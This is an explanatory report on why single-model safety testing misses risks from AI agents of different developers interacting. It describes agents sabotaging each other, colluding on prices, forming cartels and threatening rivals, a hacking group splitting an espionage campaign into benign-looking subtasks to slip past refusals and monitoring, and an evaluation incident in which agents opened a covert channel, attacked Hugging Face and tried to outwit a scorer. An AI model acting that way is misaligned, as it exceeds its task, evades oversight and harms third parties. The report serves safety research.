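# Testing how AI agents from different developers interact: why current safety evaluations miss it and what joint testing would require

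## How developers test a model, and how agents from different developers come to interact

An AI agent is a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, that runs in a loop with tools. It plans a step, acts through a browser or a payment system, reads the result and plans again. Developers, the companies that train these models, test them for safety before release, but nearly always test each model alone or with copies of itself. After release, agents that run on different developers' models interact in markets, codebases and inboxes. A cross-developer test would bring such agents together and score what the group does.

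Walmart already lets agents from the company Pactum negotiate with its suppliers, within fixed limits. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the supplier's side is still human, and treats an agent on that side as a near-term extension of a system that already works. If a supplier starts using an agent that runs on a different developer's model from the buyer's, it is unclear which company, if any, will have tested that pairing.

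Agents from different developers have normally not been tested together before they interact. Each developer tested its own model, and Pactum can rehearse only against an imitation supplier that it builds itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), written by more than forty researchers, criticized developers for building and testing AI systems in isolation. Eighteen months later, Reid and colleagues still listed joint evaluation among the open problems. Neither group audited developers' private testing, so an unpublished test of some pairing may well exist.

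Anthropic has tested agents negotiating with each other, but both sides ran on its own model, Claude. In its Project Deal, described in Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026), 69 agents bargained on behalf of Anthropic employees and closed 186 deals without human help. The company has since approached law firms to learn how hard an agent should push and how far it should trust another party's agent, according to a Financial Times story covered in The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*.

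### What an agent is made of

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To turn it into an agent, someone has to write software that converts the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model in a loop. Engineers often call all of this software the scaffold, but Reid and colleagues use "harness" for the part that runs the loop. The table lists the parts of a purchasing agent like the one above.

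| Part | What it does | Who usually controls it | In a purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Plans, and chooses the next action | The developer | Decides whether to counter an offer of $11 |
| Scaffold | Runs the loop, keeps memory, pauses for approval | The deployer, or a supplier of ready-made agents | Holds any order above $50,000 for a manager |
| Tools | Let the agent act on other systems | The deployer | Email, the stock database, the ordering system |
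| Instructions | Set the goal and the limits | The deployer for standing rules, the user for each task | "Buy 4,000 units by March, at no more than $12" |

Here, the deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, and the user is whoever gives it a task. In practice, these roles overlap with the developer's. Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents (Claude Code and Codex) with scaffolds they built themselves, and Microsoft and Amazon offer suites and frameworks that give customers most of an agent ready-made.

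A developer can test its model only with a particular scaffold, tools and instructions, which it has to choose before it knows what deployers will do. A deployer who adds a payment tool, or who changes the instruction "get a fair price" to "never accept a first offer", creates a different agent on the same model. The developer may also replace the model version behind a product without changing the product's name.

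### How a developer tests a model before release

All developers test their models in much the same order, though the details differ. They first choose which version to test, meaning one fixed state of the model. Training may continue until shortly before launch, so testers sometimes work on an earlier version than the one customers get, and then have to show that the difference is small. For some tests they use a variant without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, because they learn little from a refusal about what the model could do.

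Next the developer decides which dangerous capabilities and harmful tendencies to test for. A dangerous capability is something harmful that the model can do if it tries, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice towards a biological weapon. A harmful tendency is something harmful that it does in practice, such as deceiving the person it works for or disabling a monitor that obstructs it. Testers measure capabilities by giving the model good tools and pushing it as hard as they can. To find tendencies, they build an ordinary-looking situation that gives the model a tempting chance to misbehave, and watch what it does.

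The model then does tasks in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should keep its actions from affecting real systems. To test whether an agent can break into a network, testers might build a small imitation of a company's network, hide a file on one machine and tell the agent to fetch it. If a task involves another party, such as a customer or a colleague, testers script that party's responses or have a second model play the role. The stand-in has no deployer of its own and no stake in the outcome.

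The break-in is easy to score because a program can check whether the agent got the file. Scoring tendencies takes judgement, so people or a grading model read the transcripts. Testers need repeated runs in both cases, because the same model can act differently on the same task. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Twenty clean runs are therefore compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true misbehaviour rate of up to nearly 14%. Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes about 300 clean runs.

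The developer compares the results with its safety framework, a policy that sets out which precautions each finding requires. The thresholds usually describe a level of danger, such as real help to a novice who wants to build a weapon, and seldom specify a score, so staff have to judge whether the model's scores show that it has reached that level. If the model crosses a threshold, the framework may require stronger safeguards, a narrower release or a delay. Finally, the developer publishes a system card, which reports the tests and the decision.

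Developers study one model throughout this process, and the threshold and the release decision both concern that model. Another company's agent could replace the scripted counterparty at the sandbox stage, but nothing in the routine requires it.

### How agents come to meet

Some interactions between agents are deliberate, and the industry has settled on common protocols for them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an agent connects to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, standardises how one agent finds another and hands it work. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for programmers, lists four things that the protocol defines: a card that describes an agent and how to reach it, a task, a message, and the finished product of the task. A2A is designed to hide each agent's model, tools, memory and plan from the other.

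A cryptographic signature on the card can help establish whose agent it is. The protocol does not cover whether that agent bargains honestly or how it behaves when it interacts with the caller's own agent. The card also need not identify the model, so a deployer may not know which developers' models are interacting.

The protocols have spread quickly. More than 150 organisations back A2A, according to *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), a statement from the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both protocols. Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant and the agents inside other companies' apps, and Google Cloud and PayPal are extending it to shopping agents and merchants' agents. A common protocol also makes it easier to replace one model with another. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that firms may choose among suppliers by cost or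 speed. A firm that changes its model to save money changes one of the two models in every pairing its agent takes part in.

Agents from different developers also interact without anyone arranging it. For example, two people's assistants edit the same calendar, or several contributors to an open-source project each use a coding agent on the same codebase. A customer might also ask an AI browser to pursue a complaint with a shop's service agent, which was built for human callers.

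### Who can see and control what

In a study that the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published in August 2026, Reid and colleagues sort such interactions into three settings by how much common authority governs the agents.

In what Reid and colleagues call singular governance, one organisation governs all the agents. An example is a help desk whose agents sort tickets and reset passwords for staff. The organisation sets every agent's goals and permissions, can log every message and stop any agent, and can assemble the whole system in a sandbox before launch. It has no say over how the developer trained the model. The classification depends on who deploys the agents, so it also covers a firm that runs agents on three developers' models. Reid and colleagues count such diversity among the possible safeguards, because agents that share a model tend to share its blind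 spots. The firm can test this mixed group without the cooperation of any other deployer.

Federated governance covers several organisations whose agents work under agreed rules. The rules may come from a contract, such as one between a buyer and a regular supplier, or from a marketplace operator. Each organisation has its own logs, plus whatever the agreement obliges the others to share. By default, it cannot inspect another organisation's agent, its instructions or its state. It controls only its own agent. For everything else, it depends on the agreement, which can require disclosure or joint tests, or on whoever runs the shared infrastructure. It also loses the power to reverse its agent's actions on its own. Once the agent has placed a binding order, cancelling it depends on the other firm's goodwill or on a legal process that moves at human speed.

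In open environments, no common authority governs the agents. An organisation may not know whom the other agent works for, or even whether it is an AI agent. Past good behaviour is weak evidence, because a hostile party can fake it for a while. The organisation can control only its own conduct. It can restrict its agent to a few harmless actions, or let it deal only with agents that can prove they follow the same voluntary standards, though the infrastructure for such proof is immature. A firm can also enter an open environment unintentionally, for example when a stranger's agent calls a help line meant for human customers.

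Reid and colleagues spoke with people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that sell agents, and found that deliberately designed multi-agent systems were rare as of mid-2026. Firms had several agents but had not deliberately connected them across business functions. The exceptions were agents that met by chance through shared documents or code, and coding tools that start their own helper agents. These findings are somewhat at odds with the Agentic AI Foundation's account of A2A in production across several industries. But the foundation exists to promote the protocol, and its statement includes the number of backers but not how often agents from different companies interact. Reid and colleagues, however, consulted only a selection of firms. It seems that the infrastructure is in place but agents from different companies still interact little, at least outside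 a few large platforms.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups by what the agents are after and by whether anyone wanted them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure among agents that share a goal. For example, two self-driving cars trying to clear the road for an ambulance can block it if one pulls left and the other pulls right.

They use "conflict" broadly, for any case in which agents with different goals reach one outcome when another would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. If the buyer would pay up to $12 a unit and the supplier would accept anything above $9, any price in between is better for both than no sale, so talks that collapse because both agents bluffed count as conflict.

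Collusion is unwanted cooperation, usually in secret and at a third party's expense. For example, if two suppliers' agents match each other's price increases and never undercut each other, the buyer pays more. This can happen without the agents exchanging messages or either developer intending it, because the agents may learn that matching price increases is profitable.

The scheme leaves out failures that happen because one member of a group is incompetent or easy to hijack. Hammond and colleagues treat those separately, among the conditions that make failure more likely. They expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But more capable agents may make conflict and collusion worse, because both arise from a clash between what the agents pursue and what people want from the group.

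## Why agents that pass alone can fail together

Agents can miscoordinate, fight or collude even if each passed its own developer's tests. Those tests measure how an agent behaves on inputs the tester chose. When agents A and B interact, neither tester chooses A's inputs, because they are B's outputs, which depend on what A has just done.

Suppose two suppliers sell the same part, which costs each of them $10 and which both sell for $12. Buyers take 100 units a day from the cheaper supplier and split their orders evenly if the prices are equal, so each supplier makes a profit of $100 a day. A developer tests one supplier's agent against a scripted rival that always charges $12. The agent cuts its price to $11.50, wins all 100 orders and makes $150, so the developer concludes that it competes. In the real market, the rival is another agent, which matches any cut before buyers place their orders.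 The same cut now wins no extra orders and lowers the agent's profit to $75, so an agent that pursues profit leaves its price at $12. The test result was accurate only for a rival that never changes its price.

More generally, let *f*(*x*) be the probability that an agent misbehaves when it gets input *x*. A test estimates the average of *f* over the tester's inputs. In a group, the agent's rate of misbehaviour is the average of *f* over the inputs that the other agents produce, which may include many that the tester never tried. Even perfect knowledge of *f* would not be enough to predict every harm, because some harms involve no misbehaviour by any one agent. Neither supplier's agent in the example lied, broke a rule or ignored an instruction, but the buyers still paid more than they would have in a competitive market.

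### Four roles that interaction can play

When a failure happens in a group of agents, their interaction may have little to do with it. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, distinguishes four roles that interaction can play in a failure. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Role of interaction | What happens if you take the interaction away | Example |
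|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The failure stays much the same | A purchasing agent obeys an instruction hidden in a web page, as it would if it worked alone |
| Amplified | The failure is still possible, but less likely or less damaging | The agent passes the hidden instruction on to four colleagues, which obey it too |
| Created by combination | The failure disappears | Several agents each do a harmless-looking part of a job that any one of them would refuse as a whole |
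| Definable only for a group | The question stops making sense | Sellers' agents collude on price |

A failure that a group inherits from one of its agents is not a reason to test agents together, because a single-agent test can find it. Yang and colleagues warn that researchers can easily mistake such a failure for one that the group caused. They also note that the same arrangement of agents can raise or lower risk, depending on the models, their roles and what someone is trying to protect.

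Combining agents has already caused failures outside research. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes how a hacking group used Claude for an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group had Claude split the campaign into benign-looking subtasks, then gave them to other Claude agents. Each agent saw a request it had no reason to refuse, and Anthropic's monitoring missed the pattern.

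Agents can fail together without an attacker. In an informal experiment in Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, a simulated organisation of agents gradually developed a false picture of its own affairs, although each agent did its own job reasonably. A single agent given the same scenario and random seeds did not. This is one blogger's experiment, but it includes the single-agent comparison needed to support a claim about interaction.

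### When agents fail at the same time

Single-agent scores also don't show whether agents fail on the same cases. Suppose ten agents each fail in 1% of cases. Their individual scores are the same whether their failures are independent or correlated. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least one agent fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, and the probability that all ten fail together is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If they are perfectly correlated, as when ten copies of a model all fail on the same inputs, both probabilities are 1%.

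Whether correlation is harmful depends on what the agents do. If each of them can leak the same password, correlation reduces the chance of a leak from 9.6% to 1%. But if ten agents check the same payment, and a fraud gets through only when all of them miss it, correlation removes nearly all the protection the extra nine should add.

Even a small correlation between agents' failures can make joint failure much more likely. Suppose ten agents each fail in 1% of cases. In one case in a thousand, something fools all ten, and their other failures are independent. The probability that all ten fail together is then about one in a thousand, which is 10¹⁷ times as high as it would be if all their failures were independent.

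Developers could measure some of this without letting agents interact, by giving several agents the same inputs and checking whether they fail on the same ones. Comparing agents from different companies would require the companies to share results for each input, because overall scores don't show which inputs each agent failed on.

### Anthropic's experiments with groups of Claude agents

Copies of one model tend to act alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a run in which 30 agents started work on the same game at the same time, and 18 gave their code branch the same name. All the agents in Anthropic's experiments were Claude models, so the results cover only one developer's agents. Anthropic expects agents in real-world use to vary more, partly because they will have different backgrounds and presumably won't all be Claude.

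In an Anthropic experiment, similar behaviour brought down a shared system. The agents had to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. They had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted only 117 jobs. An agent that did this on an otherwise idle system would probably finish its job quickly, and a tester might not notice the repeated requests.

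The pricing experiment is a fuller version of the supplier example. Three to eight agents sold the same product at the same wholesale cost, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. In the simplest form of this setup, which economists call a Bertrand game, sellers undercut each other until the price is close to cost. Anthropic gave some groups a private channel, and by the third round those agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic then removed every direct means of communication, the agents still colluded by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Anthropic doesn't report how many games it ran or how far prices rose above cost, so the experiment shows that Claude agents can collude without private messages but not how often they would.

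Another experiment produced conflict instead. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one shared program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. With every model, the agents soon treated each other's changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

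The models differed mainly in how the conflict ended:

- **Mythos 5:** the agents reached a truce in 98% of episodes, meaning that all three agreed on a resolution.
- **Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6:** most episodes ended by force, with one agent locking the others out, or did not end at all.
- **Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview:** most episodes settled, usually within two hours.

Some of those truces came late. Agents on the two Mythos models often locked the others out before reversing the damage and negotiating. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better coordinated, and can use force sooner. A truce also doesn't guarantee that users get what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losing agents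 then gave up on their users' instructions.

None of the three instructions in this experiment was harmful. Anthropic says it based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use, which makes the result harder to dismiss as contrived.

The hidden-information votes give the clearest comparison between a group and a single agent. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. Anthropic gave all four agents facts that favoured the worse option, and gave individual agents the additional facts that should have decided the vote for the better one. In 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17–36% of the time, which is worse than chance because the shared facts favoured the other option. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, so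 the groups evidently failed because they didn't combine their facts, not because they couldn't judge them.

Some of these problems grow with the number of agents. When Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game, larger groups got a smaller share of their code changes accepted into the shared program, with steep drops for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most clashes by rarely working on each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted.

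### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented real case took place during a developer's own safety testing. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel and meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. Some of the agents found a way to leave each other messages through an internal service they all used. By July 13, five days later, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

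These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with an impossible task looked for ways to cheat, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to find out how the automatic scorer worked. They had concluded that it would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. Hundreds of agents spent days trying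 to get around this scorer, but Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI didn't use one.

Wijk and colleagues think that the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. One reason is that agents could divide up the work. A single coordinating agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Another reason is that some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, just to give the others information. An agent working alone would gain nothing from that, so a single-agent test would be unlikely to reveal this behavior.

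The group also restrained its members, but rarely. In one case, an agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first one dropped it. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but most went on anyway. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

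The incident is probably not a good guide to how ordinary products will behave, because OpenAI had deliberately turned off some safeguards for these tests. OpenAI later found that its standard instructions and scaffold could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. The independent investigation is also limited, because Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read by hand and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse most of it. They caught the model making errors and say they cannot rule out deliberate deception.

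All the agents in the incident came from OpenAI, but another developer's models have done something similar. According to Anderson, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate evaluation runs. Anderson considers that case less serious.

### How far the group changed its members

The message board clearly changed what the agents could do, since they used credentials and tools that other agents had found. Researchers disagree about how much it changed what the agents were willing to do.

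The speed of the attack suggests that the agents strongly influenced one another. On July 11, one agent showed that a first break-in technique worked. Within hours, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. One wrote in its reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Redwood Research proposes that developers may be training this into their models. Agents that learn to work as helpers for other agents may also learn to comply with their peers' requests and copy what they do, even when the peers are misbehaving. OpenAI trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and believes that this training led to their habit of improvising other channels. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) makes the strongest claim, treating the incident reports as clear evidence that goals and ideas pass between agents much as culture passes between people.

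Anderson, research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, also thinks the group made its members' failings worse, but he doubts that anyone yet knows by how much. The 90% figure covers only agents that were active on the message board, and the 1,200 that ever used it were a small minority of those OpenAI started. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the example of others may have done little more than help these agents justify what they were already doing.

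The agents' stated reasons partly fit this more cautious reading. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. The model classified 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. Also, an agent that joined to learn about the scorer might never have thought of attacking Hugging Face if others had not suggested it.

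The obvious way to settle this would be to run the same agents on the same impossible tasks without a message board, but Wijk and colleagues had no access to the research model that led the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could no longer use it either.

### Would robust single agents be enough?

There is a serious argument that none of this calls for testing agents together. Security engineers already design programs to treat all outside input as untrusted, and an agent could do the same. It would treat a message from another agent as a claim that may be false, never as an order, and would keep to its own user's limits whatever the other agents did. In the notation above, if *f*(*x*) is close to zero for every input *x*, it no longer matters which inputs the other agents produce.

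This approach has large practical advantages. A developer can attack its own model with hostile messages without a competitor's help. The results also apply to agents that don't exist yet, whereas a test of one pairing may be out of date as soon as either company releases a new version.

The Hugging Face incident offers some support for this view. Each of the 700 agents went beyond the limits of its task. An agent that had reported its task as impossible would have had no reason to search for a message board, and a developer can test whether an agent will do so by giving a single agent an impossible task. OpenAI now has an evaluation of whether a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. Anderson accepts that a single-agent test could in theory bring out the same bad behaviour, but says that such a test could not predict how a large group of agents would develop or what the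 group could do.

Experiments on how ideas spread also support making individual agents robust. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents on a shared coding project and gave one instructions to spread a belief. They used a language model to rewrite those instructions over many generations, keeping the versions that spread the belief best. They counted another agent as infected if its final notes clearly advocated the belief.

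Even with this optimisation, harmful beliefs spread less well than benign ones. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model, but not among those on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. A brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but limited for now, and they expect larger and more capable groups to strain these defences more.

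A filter for harmful messages would still miss harmless ideas that distract agents from their task. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents started a whale conservation project in the middle of their coding task, and whoever was paying for the code would have lost the work. Anderson also suggests that harmful ideas may have spread at low rates partly because the kinds of ideas that would spread in a real group are hard to simulate.

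Working in a group also seems to add less to agents' raw ability than the Hugging Face incident might suggest. Anthropic had 45 agents running its Mythos Preview model search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, using a shared forum to coordinate. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the chunks of text that models process. Agents that worked separately on assigned parts of the code found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. Anthropic judges the two methods comparable per token on the same code. The coordinated agents found about three times as many flaws per token overall, but they could search anywhere, and about half of the flaws they found were outside the code assigned to the separate agents.

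If that held generally, a developer could estimate a group's ability from a single agent's results and the group's budget. But finding flaws is easy to divide among agents, because one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. Anderson expects real attacks to benefit more from coordination, since attackers can combine several weaknesses and act in many places before anyone responds.

Collusion is the hardest case for the view that robust single agents are enough. In Anthropic's pricing game without messages, the agents received only public prices from each other. The prices were genuine and contained no instructions, and a seller has to look at them to compete. Distrusting the other agents gives no protection here, because nothing they send is an attack. Each agent also does what its own user wants, and the collusion harms only the buyers.

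Single-agent testing would catch the behaviour in the supplier example if the developer scripted a rival that matches every price cut and checked whether the agent still competes. Developers would do well to try this. But the tester has to think of the rival's strategy first, and agents that interact for months may settle on an arrangement that nobody thought to script.

The espionage campaign that Anderson describes poses a similar problem. Each agent received an ordinary-looking request from an agent above it. Even a suspicious agent could have found nothing wrong with its request, because the harm came from how the requests combined. An agent that refused all such requests would also refuse a lot of legitimate work.

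More distrust also causes problems. Anthropic tested whether a single Claude agent could notice that one of its four scripted informants was lying, by spotting contradictions with the other three. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept making the right decision about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A more suspicious agent would do better on this test. In the hidden-information votes, however, the group needs to believe the one member whose evidence contradicts everyone else's, and a more suspicious agent may dismiss that evidence. Anthropic therefore argues that turning scepticism up or down will fix one failure and make the other worse. People handle this with reputations, courts and peer review, which make trust depend on who is speaking and what they stand to lose, but agents have little of that yet.

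Training a model to stand up to other agents can encourage collusion. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels and threaten rivals. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed this to training in running a business and training to resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training. In a test that measured only resistance to hostile messages, the same training might well have looked like an improvement.

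## What current evaluations cover, and why they stop at the company's own models

Vending-Bench Arena, the simulated market in which Claude formed cartels, is one of very few tests in developers' system cards that make agents deal with other agents. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that the only others were in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, which has some basic tests of how well agents work together.

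Anderson's list left out a search test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, in which that model directed other Claude models. Anthropic reported another multi-agent search score, for Opus 4.6, in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published eight days after Anderson's article, reported a test of how a model reacts to messages from other agents. None of these tests put two developers' models together, and the Claude tests measured only how well a team of models did its work.

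| Model tested | Task | Who else took part | What the developer measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Searching the web | Claude models working under it | Accuracy |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Searching the web | Other Claude agents | Accuracy |
| Claude Opus 5 | Searching the web, rebuilding programs | Copies of Opus 5 | Accuracy, speed and cost |
| GPT-6 Astra and its smaller siblings | Browsing, with a message board within reach | Nobody: OpenAI filled the board in advance | Whether the model joined in, and whether it obeyed |

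### Teams of Claude agents

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers teamwork in the most detail. Anthropic tried two arrangements. In one, five or ten agents all read the task and message each other, with one acting as lead. In the other, a lead agent creates helpers as it works, and each helper sees only the lead's instructions, not the original task.

On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, the team of ten scored 93.6%, about three points better than the best single agent. The team was also almost six times as fast as a single agent with a large token budget. On ProgramBench, where agents must rebuild a program without seeing its source code, a team of five reached a score of 0.6 in less than half the time a single agent needed. The teams used more tokens, so a customer who uses a team is mostly paying for speed.

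Anthropic lists these tests under capabilities, but the same arrangements could serve as safety tests. The helpers in Anthropic's second arrangement see only their own part of the job, like the agents that the hackers behind the 2025 espionage campaign relied on. A tester could give the lead agent a harmful task and count how often the helpers carry out their parts.

A correction to the Opus 4.6 card shows how an accuracy score can hide behaviour that matters for safety. Anthropic rechecked the search results for answers that agents had reached in unintended ways, and flagged 11 in the agent team's results. It then removed the leaked answers and reran those questions, which lowered the team's score from 86.81% to 86.57%. The change hardly matters for accuracy, but a safety tester would want to know how the team found the leaks and whether a single agent would have used them too.

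### OpenAI's message board

The Hugging Face incident prompted OpenAI to start testing how its models behave around other agents. In one test, OpenAI gave a model an ordinary browsing task on a computer with no internet connection. The browser could still open a message board, where messages urged the model to disclose private information, promise future favours or approve access that it shouldn't. OpenAI revised the set-up repeatedly to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates don't measure how often models behave badly in ordinary use. The table covers the runs in which each model found the board.

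| Model | Tried to communicate | Did what the messages urged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI also read the models' reasoning on ExploitGym tasks like those in the incident, looking for signs that they hoped to find other agents. In a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, 43% included some speculation about other agents and how to contact them. For Astra, the figure was under 4%, and it arguably tried to make contact in 0.2% of cases.

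These are large improvements, but neither test contains a second agent with a task of its own. The tests measure how a model reacts to messages, or to the idea that other agents might be around, but they can't measure how two agents would change each other's behaviour over a long exchange, which is what happened in July. OpenAI describes the work as unfinished. It has noticed its agents contacting other agents that the same user is running in Codex, and none of these measurements captures that.

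In late September, OpenAI added results for dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and work across their users' email, Slack and text messages. OpenAI's policy for dots restricts contact with agents outside their ecosystem unless the user explicitly asks for it. In the message-board test, dots never engaged with the board. This is a sensible way to handle unwanted contact, but a user who tells a dot to haggle with a supplier's agent has asked for the contact, and the test doesn't measure how the haggling would go.

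OpenAI let two of its models react to each other when it tested dots against malicious emails. An attacking model wrote an email, saw how the dot responded and which tools it used, and then wrote a better one. None of the 2,638 attempts succeeded, which is an impressive result. A developer can run this kind of single-agent robustness test without help from a competitor. However, the test covered only hostile senders, and each attempt faced a dot with no memory of the earlier emails, so neither model could build or exploit a relationship with the other.

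Some developers now sell groups of agents as a product. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) promotes the model's multi-agent capabilities, and customers can run it as either a single agent or a group. xAI assessed Grok for malicious use, loss of control and several dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons and hacking. These assessments are reasonable for either mode, but they wouldn't show what happens in a market where Grok trades with Claude.

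### Agent products and academic benchmarks

Most companies that sell agents publish much less than this. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of public information about 30 agent products, found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Companies may well test more than they disclose, but deployers can only rely on what is public. For most products, they can't find out how the agent behaves on its own, let alone with other agents.

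Academic researchers can buy access to several developers' models and have no product of their own to protect, but their evaluations also seem to leave the gap open. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution was to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. In 42 of them, the researchers fixed the group's members before the run began. In the other two, agents could start a limited number of further agents, but one administrator controlled them all.

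A group with fixed members can still include models from several developers, and the audit doesn't count how many groups did. These studies leave out interactions between companies, where agents with different owners find each other, decide how far to trust each other, and may later have to cut each other off. The studies mostly start after someone has settled these matters.

Many of them also can't tell whether interaction caused the failures they found. Yang and colleagues counted 21 works on failures that a single agent could also have. Only six of these ran a single agent for comparison, so the other 15 may have found failures that the group merely inherited. For failures that only a group can have, such as collusion, the right comparison keeps the group but changes how its members are connected, for example by cutting a channel between two of them. Of 36 works on such failures, 12 made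 a comparison of this kind. (Some works fall into both counts.)

Their results are also hard to combine. Thirteen works calculated an attack success rate, but they didn't all count the same thing. If one study counts the messages that fool an agent and another counts the runs that end in harm, a rate of 60% means something different in each. Twenty works recorded everything the agents did, but only one of these also mapped which events depended on which. Without such a map, a tester may see that one agent received a malicious message and another later misused a tool, but not know whether the message contributed to the misuse.

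### Thresholds for models, not groups

Developers plan much of their safety testing around safety frameworks that set thresholds for models. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts by identifying the capability levels at which a frontier model could pose severe risk. Anthropic begins its risk assessments with evaluations of individual models, and its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons describe what a model could help people do. OpenAI likewise defines its "High" level of hacking ability as a property of a model.

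A capability threshold set for a single model can cover some group behaviour. If ten Claude agents could plan an attack that one could not, Anthropic could reasonably treat this as a capability of Claude, because any customer could assemble the same team. OpenAI acknowledges that its capability scores are lower bounds, and that new interactions or a different scaffold might bring out more. But if a Claude agent and a GPT agent together could do something that no team of only Claude agents or only GPT agents could, it would be unclear whose threshold they had crossed. Neither developer would have discovered the joint capability through its own tests.

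The frameworks are also limited to a few kinds of harm. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; and harmful manipulation. It also includes an exploratory approach to misalignment. If a joint test found that sellers' agents from two developers collude on price in 30% of markets, the result wouldn't clearly fall into any of these categories. The developers could still act on it, but they would have no guidance from their frameworks on how to respond.

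Developers sometimes change their overall judgement because of something that happened outside the usual tests. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low". Its August 2026 Risk Report explains that recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. So a developer can take evidence seriously without a formal threshold, though in this case the evidence came from incidents that had already happened.

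### Future counterparts

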